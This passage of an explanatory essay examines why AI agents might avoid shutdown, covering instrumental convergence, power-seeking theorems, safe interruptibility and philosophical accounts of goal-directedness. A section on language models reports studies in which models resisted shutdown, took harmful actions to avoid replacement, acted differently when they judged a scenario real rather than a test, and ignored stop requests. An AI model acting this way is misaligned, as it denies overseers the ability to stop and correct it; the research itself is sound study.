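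If the risk is only 5 per cent, the plain plan is worth 7.695 and the robot doesn't take the precaution. The two plans are equal at 10 per cent, where the chance of staying on equals the discount. The size of the reward doesn't affect this threshold, because both plans lead to the same delivery. A robot rewarded for stealing parcels would start taking the precaution at the same risk.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that AI systems would try to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their goals. Bostrom (2012) generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some means help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive if it could help achieve that goal then, even if it places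 no value on survival itself. Bostrom does not use Omohundro's word "drive" for this kind of reason, because people can do something for the sake of other things they want without having a drive to do it, as most do when they file tax returns.

An agent also has a reason to keep its present goals. The parcel robot has this reason if it predicts that a new operator will set it to sorting letters, because it then predicts fewer deliveries. Bostrom considers this reason more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will make deals with it. The argument assumes the agent judges the future by its present goal. A robot that only counted the points it would receive would favour an operator who gave it 10 points for standing still.

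### What the robot has to predict

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agents that resist shutdown are those that understand enough about the world to connect being shut down with the later failure of their goals. Many capable planners lack this understanding. AlphaZero, for example, models only board positions, so it could never plan to protect the computer it runs on.

The robot's choice also depends on what happens after it is off. Suppose a second robot then takes over, and the first values a delivery equally whichever robot makes it. If the second robot's work is worth $v$, the plain plan at a 30 per cent risk is worth 5.67 + 0.3$v$, which beats the precaution's 7.29 when $v$ is above 5.4. A moderately good replacement therefore removes the reason for self-protection, unless the robot counts only the reward it receives itself.

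Finally, shutdown has to be worse than carrying on. Suppose the robot loses 1 point at every step, even when standing still, and gains only 1 for a delivery. Going straight to the door is then worth −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and fetching the key first is worth −1.09. If the robot loses no points for being shut down, shutdown is worth 0 and is the best possible outcome for it.

### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Alex Turner and four co-authors worked out how many goals "almost any goal" covers for a class of mathematical environments. Suppose the parcel robot's day can end at the flat, at the depot, at the café or with the robot switched off, and its reward depends only on which of these happens. Any four different reward values can be assigned to these endings in 24 orders. "Off" gets the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the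 best policy keeps the robot running. If there were 99 endings besides "off", shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

The theorems generalise this argument. Roughly, if one action leaves open everything that another does, or a matching copy of it, the first is optimal for at least half of the ways of reshuffling any reward function. The paper defines a state's *power* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. More power doesn't always make an action better, however, because going where there are more options can be a detour. In one small example, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first move is not more likely to be optimal.

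The result assumes a finite environment and an agent that already acts optimally in it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends it to agents that are only nearly optimal. A more serious difficulty is that the theorems are about what holds for most reward functions, whereas designers choose rewards for particular purposes. Training may also fail to produce an agent that maximises those rewards, as Turner himself argued a year later. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramár tried to close this gap. They assumed that a trained agent ends up with a goal consistent with all the rewards it received in training, and proved under further simplifying assumptions that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof still assumes that the agent has learned a definite goal, and the CoinRun experiments give some reason to doubt this.

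In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. The first bias might even favour shutdown, if staying on made the future less certain.

### Ideal agents that can die

The parcel robot protects itself so that it can make deliveries. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an agent for which survival becomes almost the only aim. In it, Ring and Orseau imagined ideal agents in a world that can rewrite their programs, each with a "delusion box" that lets the agent replace its inputs with whatever it chooses.

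An agent that maximises reward uses the box to give itself the highest reward for ever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of a possible 1 without the box, it will use the box when it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists. From then on it has nothing to gain, and it can lose reward only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau analysed a simple case in which the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always gets zero reward. In that case, the reward agent's best policy is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact.

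The other three agents they compared behave differently:

- The goal-seeking agent can use the box to fake the observations that count as success, but it then stops seeing dangers. It may look for a safe place first, or pursue the goal honestly.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its inputs correctly, so it is tempted to feed itself predictable ones. This also blinds it to threats.
- The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. It protects its program in order to go on learning, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

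Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally. The equivalence with the survival agent also depends on the agent pursuing the reward signal itself, and Byrnes and Turner doubt that learning from reward usually produces such an agent.

Even when an agent pursues reward, whether it tries to preserve itself can depend on where its designer sets zero on the reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every world a computer could simulate. No real computer could run it. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that it dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They proved that such an agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with zero reward, although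 nothing in its program represents death.

Death counts as a reward of 0, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is the worst possible outcome. Martin and colleagues showed that a version of the agent that knows its environment will then avoid any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If a large enough constant is subtracted from every reward to make them all negative, death still counts as 0, so it becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would not change an ordinary agent's choices. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect to build an agent that ends itself once it is competent enough, though they admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers.

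Their paper also shows how learning can make an agent less careful. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe and that every step carries a 10 per cent risk of death. If it survives 20 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of only 11 per cent. This happens even if the world really is risky, because only the agent's own death would count as evidence against safety. AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes therefore goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

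### Learning rules that ignore the switch

An agent can also learn by trial and error to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. The paper's own example is a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to switch it off and carry it in, and it earns nothing. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

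Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy rather than as something that happens to it in the world. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Suppose the parcel robot is holding the key, and on 30 per cent of days its operator makes it choose the action "stop for the day", which has a value of 0. The model-free rule that the parcel robot used earlier, known as *Q-learning*, updates the value of fetching the key from the *best* action available next. That action is still to try the door, so fetching the key keeps its value of 8.1. Another standard rule, *Sarsa*, uses the action $a'$ that the robot actually takes next:

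$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

On 30 per cent of days $Q(s',a')$ is 0, so the value of fetching the key settles at around 5.67, the same figure that the planner calculated. The Sarsa robot would gain by taking the precaution, which is worth 7.29, and the Q-learning robot would not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a Q-learning robot stays indifferent to interruptions if it keeps trying every action in every state. They also showed that engineers can modify Sarsa, and even some ideal agents, to be indifferent too.

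So learning from reward doesn't by itself produce resistance to shutdown. But the Q-learning robot is indifferent because it acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, when in fact someone will. An agent that planned with an accurate model of its operator would predict the interruptions. It would then have the same reason as the planner to avoid them, unless its designers made it disregard that prediction.

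### When staying alive comes first

All these arguments start with a goal and derive self-preservation from it. The philosopher Hans Jonas reversed the order in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living thing must keep replacing its matter, or it ceases to exist. Jonas thought this need gives it a stake in what happens to it, and that its other purposes arise from that stake. He rejected the account of purpose that Wiener and his colleagues had based on machines such as the torpedo, which carries out a purpose but has nothing to lose if it misses.

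Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-maintenance isn't enough to explain why one situation is worse than another, since a system either keeps itself going or doesn't. He therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to turn away in time. A bacterium swimming towards sugar compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. On Di Paolo's view, sugar matters to the bacterium because its survival depends on it, even though nothing inside the bacterium predicts starvation. The set points of homeostatic reward look similar to survival limits, but a programmer could put them into a machine that needs neither food nor water, and by Jonas's standard the machine would have no stake in them.

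This is an attractive account of where the first values came from, but it fits badly with the origin claim, since the bacterium's need for sugar comes before any reward. It has more trouble explaining goals that shorten life. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die, and many octopus mothers stop eating while they guard their eggs. A defender can say that such behaviour maintains the species or family line, but then the individual's own survival no longer explains its goals. The theory also implies that the parcel robot has no goals of its own, however well it plans. Anyone who thinks planning is enough for having a goal will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

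Animals can also avoid danger without predicting death or learning from reward. Yilmaz and Meister reported in 2013 that laboratory mice fled to a shelter or froze when a dark disc expanded above them, as the shape of a diving bird would. Most did so the first time they saw it. Natural selection is enough to explain this, because mice that had to learn to avoid hawks left fewer descendants.

An outcome devaluation test, applied to survival, could distinguish the mouse's flight from the robot's precaution. The robot stops protecting itself once a good enough replacement is ready to finish the delivery, because its survival no longer serves its goal. The mouse would presumably run from the disc even if its survival served no further goal.

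### What language models do when told to stop

Language models sometimes say they prefer to stay on, and some keep working after being told to stop. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that in questionnaires by Perez and colleagues (2023), models trained more on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The paper's own test makes a small model choose between KEEP and STOP, but the paper states that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

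In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Many models took harmful actions that might prevent their replacement, and some did so even when it posed no threat to the goal they had been given. Those cases are hard to explain as attempts to achieve the assigned goal. But the models could have been continuing a familiar story, since many stories describe machines that resist being switched off. One of the models, Claude Opus 4, acted harmfully in 55.1 per cent of cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of cases where it stated that it was a test.

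*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary situations. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of software work and recorded what the model did next. The study ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 50 tasks from each of three collections, and six different requests at ten points in each task. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases in one collection, 1.4 per cent in another and 3.6 per cent in Terminal-Bench 2, where the tasks involve typing commands into a computer.

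Biyani and colleagues had run a smaller set of tests before adding the signature check. They had also hidden fake requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
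| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore come from unclear instructions. Without the check, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. It also ignored all but one of the fake ones, which suggests that it distrusted the source. Some models also misread the purpose of the request. When told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

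Unclear instructions don't explain every failure to comply, because some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. In the collection of real developers' conversations, 60.8 per cent of the failures to comply came after a successful check. The models' outputs often gave the task's priority or near completion as the reason, but this doesn't establish why the models carried on.

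One of the six requests resembles a devaluation test. It told the model that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes, so finishing no longer served any purpose. With the signature check available, this message produced the fewest failures to stop in each of the three collections. In the developers' conversations the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain instruction to stop now. We would expect this if the models carried on to finish the task and not to keep themselves running. The evidence is only suggestive, because the messages also differed in wording, and without the signature check a request from a human overseer produced the fewest failures. The study didn't examine whether a model would try to prevent a request from being sent.

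*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that a model's description of itself is also a cause of its behaviour. In one of its experiments, an AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and its own shutdown. Changing the identity in its instructions affected the outcome about as much as changing its goal did.

The planning account can accommodate this. If a model takes itself to be one running conversation, shutdown ends it, but if it takes itself to be a character that many copies share, the loss of one copy may matter little to it. Its predictions about how shutdown would affect its goal could therefore change with its identity. But a new identity might instead give the model a different character to imitate, and the model might resist or accept shutdown because that character would, without predicting the consequences. An experimenter could try to separate these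 explanations by keeping the identity fixed and telling the model that a competent successor will finish its task. A planner that cares only about the task should then accept shutdown, whereas a model imitating a character that wants to survive should keep resisting.

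## Is a goal in the system or in the observer's description?

An experimenter might tell a language model that a successor will finish its task, to try to find out whether the model is pursuing the task or imitating a character. She assumes that there is a fact to discover. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have a goal is just to behave in ways that people can predict well by supposing that one has it. If he was right, prediction and reward learning may produce such behaviour, but they are not part of what a goal is.

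### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, she assumes that it works as its maker intended, which is how most people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven without looking inside it. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

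Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow the currents through its chips and probably hasn't read its program. But she can still look for the best reply to her last move and expect the computer to play it.

A thermostat is a borderline case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "It wants the room to stay near 20 degrees" is no shorter or more useful than "if the room is colder than the setting, it switches on the heater". Describing a goal works even less well for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. Dennett also thought that a thermostat's goal is very unspecific, since the same device could control the water in a tank if someone connected it to a different sensor and valve.

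In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett answered the charge that his view makes goals a useful fiction. He argued that a pattern in some data is real, even if nobody notices it, if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every item. Suppose the parcel robot makes 1,000 moves, each in one of four directions. Listing them all takes 2 bits per move, or 2,000 bits. If 980 of the moves follow the only shortest route to the flat, an observer with a map can state the goal and list the 20 exceptions. Each exception takes about 12 bits, 10 to identify the move and 2 for what the robot did instead, so the exceptions take about 240 bits in total.

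Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour. One might attribute a simple goal with many exceptions, and the other a complicated goal with few. Both could predict well, and he thought there might be no further fact about which was right.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, finds this view too dependent on the interpreter. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, much as the success of gravitational explanations is evidence that gravity exists. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On his view, something in the system has to explain why the stance works.

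### A table of answers

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour as sensibly as a person. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one so far and sends back the next line. The intentional stance works on this machine, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

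Dennett replied that the table would be too large to build, so any real machine that talks this well must work in some other way. Even if the judge speaks 300 times in the hour and never has more than two sensible things to say, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block had foreseen this reply and answered that he was asking what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a definition. Block's answer seems right, but it doesn't affect List, who uses the stance only as evidence about real systems.

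For noughts and crosses, a table listing a move for every position is small enough to build. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares such a table with a program that searches ahead, and suggests changing the rules so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The searching program uses the new rules and plays perfectly again, while the table keeps producing its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Both programs seemed to be trying to win under the old rules, but only the searching program still fits that description under the new ones.

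Shah also suggests that people may attribute goals to a system whenever they have no better way to predict it. Someone who knows only that OpenAI Five wants to win at Dota 2 will expect it to cope with any trick. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can predict that it will do badly against tricks that never came up in those games, such as standing still to turn invisible. The second prediction, which takes the design stance, is more accurate. The program may still have a goal, but knowing that goal is less useful for predicting its behaviour than its record of success suggests.

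### Too many goals fit

An observer who takes the intentional stance still has to decide which goal to attribute. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers try to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. If all outcomes are worth 0, the agent can't do better by acting differently, so this reward is compatible with anything it does.

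Even after excluding constant rewards, an observer who allows for mistakes faces a second unknown, the rule that turns an agent's reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule the *planner*, and it includes all the agent's biases. Suppose the woman who goes out for coffee can choose coffee or tea at the bakery, and always chooses coffee. Each row of the table gives a reward and a planner that together predict this choice.

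| Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Coffee |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever the rewards are | Coffee |

A woman who always chooses coffee may like it and choose well, dislike it and choose as badly as possible, or be indifferent and choose from habit. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because an observer can make each one fit everything she does. The difference still matters to an assistant trying to help her, which would bring her tea if it thought she disliked coffee.

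Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer who always prefers the simplest explanation may choose an absurd one, because the odd explanations are no more complicated than the sensible one. A program for the woman who dislikes coffee and chooses badly is the sensible program with two minus signs added. A program for pure habit needs only a list of what she does in each situation and a reward of zero. A believable account of a person is longer than either, because it has to specify her biases. As an example of such a bias, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

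People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

For a machine, the difference in sign may be only a matter of notation. If the parcel robot stored −10 for a delivery and always picked the lowest number, nobody would say that it hated deliveries. In a person, the sign matters if there is some other mark of what she wants, such as enjoyment. The pure-habit explanation, however, describes a different mechanism, which an experimenter could test by spoiling the coffee, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats' pellets. But behaviour alone cannot decide the matter, because someone can always add the changed behaviour to the list of habits.

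Some writers have hoped that consistent preferences would show that an agent has a goal. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, an observer can assign her probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. In a second post from 2018, Shah argued that such theorems, called *representation theorems*, don't show that an agent has a goal in any interesting sense, because someone can find a utility function for any behaviour.

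For example, a customer who swaps tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea, paying a penny each time, seems to have circular preferences, which Savage's conditions rule out. But if "coffee after tea" and "coffee after juice" count as different outcomes, her preferences need not be circular. In the extreme case, an outcome is the whole history of what the agent saw and did. A robot that only twitches then maximises a utility of 1 for histories in which it always twitches and 0 for all others. Likewise, any policy maximises the reward of +1 for every action it prescribes. Attributing a goal to a system is therefore informative only if the observer restricts which goals to consider.

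### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. A *device* chooses each move according to what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are about 280 trillion such rules, even without allowing for random mistakes. An *agent* takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

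$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed path averaged over all the goals and error rates, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the devices. An explanation that needs a very particular rule has a low average probability, because that rule is only one of many in the average.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
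| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and because few simple devices would have reached a balloon that was so hard to get to. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, so it would probably not count the wall-following maze solver as an agent.

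In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who considered only agents with a fixed goal would conclude that the triangle was a device, while one who allowed for agents that change goals would conclude from the same path, with overwhelming confidence, that it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on what the observer already knows and can calculate, so they call their definition relative.

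Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that such methods consider only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, going left becomes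 the better choice. The mouse is an agent if it would switch to going left after learning about the change.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy, since it no longer adapts once the engineers stop changing it.

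Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, thought there was a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, even without search, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. So two attempts to make Dennett's idea exact seem to lead to different conclusions about the same network. They differ over whether a goal has to explain only the games the network plays or also what it would do if the stones behaved differently.

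The cooler test also resembles the experiments in which psychologists changed what a rat's lever did. But a mouse could pass the test by trial and error, without predicting anything, and so could the model-free parcel robot as long as it kept learning. Kenton and colleagues' definition is therefore weaker than the mechanism claim.

### How goal-directed is the mouse?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision among $n$ actions,

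$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s)+\ln n\big],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}$$

$U(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi$ is the system's real policy. The observer predicts the system's actions with $\pi_\beta$, a policy that favours actions with high utility. The larger $\beta$ is, the more strongly $\pi_\beta$ favours them, from random choice at $\beta = 0$ to always choosing the best action as $\beta$ grows without limit. The observer uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best, so the measure doesn't assume that the system is competent.

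Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

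A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity again. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could give such a mouse a negative score.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The best policies then scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because success was weaker evidence that they were aiming at it. The score stayed high when the researchers let the method search for the goal that fitted best, because the policies headed for the nearest squares of the target and so behaved as though only those squares were the goal.

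To avoid trivial goals, MEG lets the observer choose which features of the world the goal may concern and leave out the system's own actions. If the goal may concern the actions themselves, every policy that never chooses at random gets the highest possible score, just as the twitching robot maximises its own utility. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the feature that the system's goal actually concerns, the score may be misleadingly low.

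Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their cases, the mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0, the same as a mouse with no interest in cheese. The alchemist would also score 0. Dennett's own version of the stance handles these cases better because it attributes beliefs as well as desires. An observer can predict the alchemist's behaviour from his false belief that the stone exists.

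Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether cream cheese would do, and whether it would come for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. An experimenter can answer many of these questions by offering the mouse the alternatives, but she can't offer them all, so the boundaries of the goal remain uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't extend to whether a hungry mouse that finds its way round every new obstacle to the cheese is after food, so their conclusion seems stronger than their examples support.

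They add that prediction becomes harder when two mice compete for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walking away, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, the observer must model what each thinks about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo and Simon McGregor took beliefs as their starting point. In work from 2021 and 2022, they asked when the internal states of a machine can count as beliefs about a hidden world. An observer proposes an interpretation $\psi$ that assigns a set of probabilities to each internal state $m$. If the machine moves to state $f(m,o)$ on receiving the input $o$, the interpretation has to satisfy

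$$\psi(f(m,o))=\text{Bayes}(\psi(m),o)$$

An observer can interpret a machine as having beliefs only if each new state stands for the belief that a rational agent would reach from the old belief and the input. To interpret the machine as having a goal too, the observer must find a reward for which the machine's actions are the best ones given those beliefs.

This is a demanding condition for any particular set of beliefs, but some interpretations satisfy it too easily. A stone has one state and never does anything. We can interpret it as an agent that treats all its inputs as uninformative, so its beliefs never change, and that receives the same reward whatever happens. The stone then passes both parts of the test, since any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, as Ng and Russell noticed. An interpretation therefore has to be useful as well as consistent, as Dennett had said.

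### A language model with an imperfect map

Everitt and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. They estimated each model's abilities from its performance on subtasks, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Most of the models did worse than that, so by this measure they were not fully goal-directed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

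*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines whether a model's mistakes make sense given what it believes. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid, choosing one step at a time, with the whole grid provided as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open spaces to mazes. In open grids every move was optimal, but in mazes only 66.6 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

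The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who attributed only the stated goal to the model would have missed this, but would still have predicted most of its moves.

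To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a probe to read the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and its predicted positions for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it was poor at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, these included 82.5 per cent of all the model's moves and 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid.

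Many moves that seem not to pursue the goal may therefore be sensible given the model's imprecise map of the grid. Some of the agreement between the moves and the decoded map is probably chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards a goal in an open area. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The decoded maps did better when the researchers considered several likely positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

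Another probe was trained to decode the model's next ten moves. It identified the next move in 41.5 per cent of cases before the model reasoned about the grid in text, and in 66.5 per cent afterwards. Over the same interval, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The probe could rarely decode a long plan. At best, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

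In preliminary tests of whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced its activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Its choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing single layers at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network took a different route when they edited its plan, so the evidence for an inner goal is much better for that network. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about them.

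### Does the pattern need prediction behind it?

The formal versions of the stance describe an agent in much the same terms as the mechanism claim does. For example, Orseau and colleagues calculated the best route to each balloon from the results of every move and a reward for arriving. But these predictions and rewards are part of the observer's calculation. The observer can use the Bellman equation to predict the moves of a noughts-and-crosses table that contains no predictions or rewards.

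Dennett's definition is therefore an alternative to the identity claim. Under his definition, the program that searches ahead has the goal of winning, although it never learned from reward, and the woman's chance double has the goal of getting coffee, although she has no past. Under the strict form of the identity claim, neither has a goal.

A defender of the identity claim could avoid the conflict by saying that a system predicts and learns from reward whenever it is useful to describe it that way. Dennett's test and the claim would then agree in more cases, but the claim would no longer describe how a system works. If the defender also dropped the requirement of usefulness, even the twitching robot would count as predicting and learning from reward.

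If the success of the stance is only evidence, as List proposes, the identity claim is one hypothesis about what explains that success. Prediction and reward learning could explain why the woman stays predictable when her street closes, her usual café shuts or the coffee turns out to be bad. Kenton and colleagues found that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them, which gives the origin claim some support. The defender must then choose between two accounts of a chess network that has stopped learning. Either the goal of winning belongs to the network only together with its training, or the network has the goal now, even though reward no longer changes anything in it.
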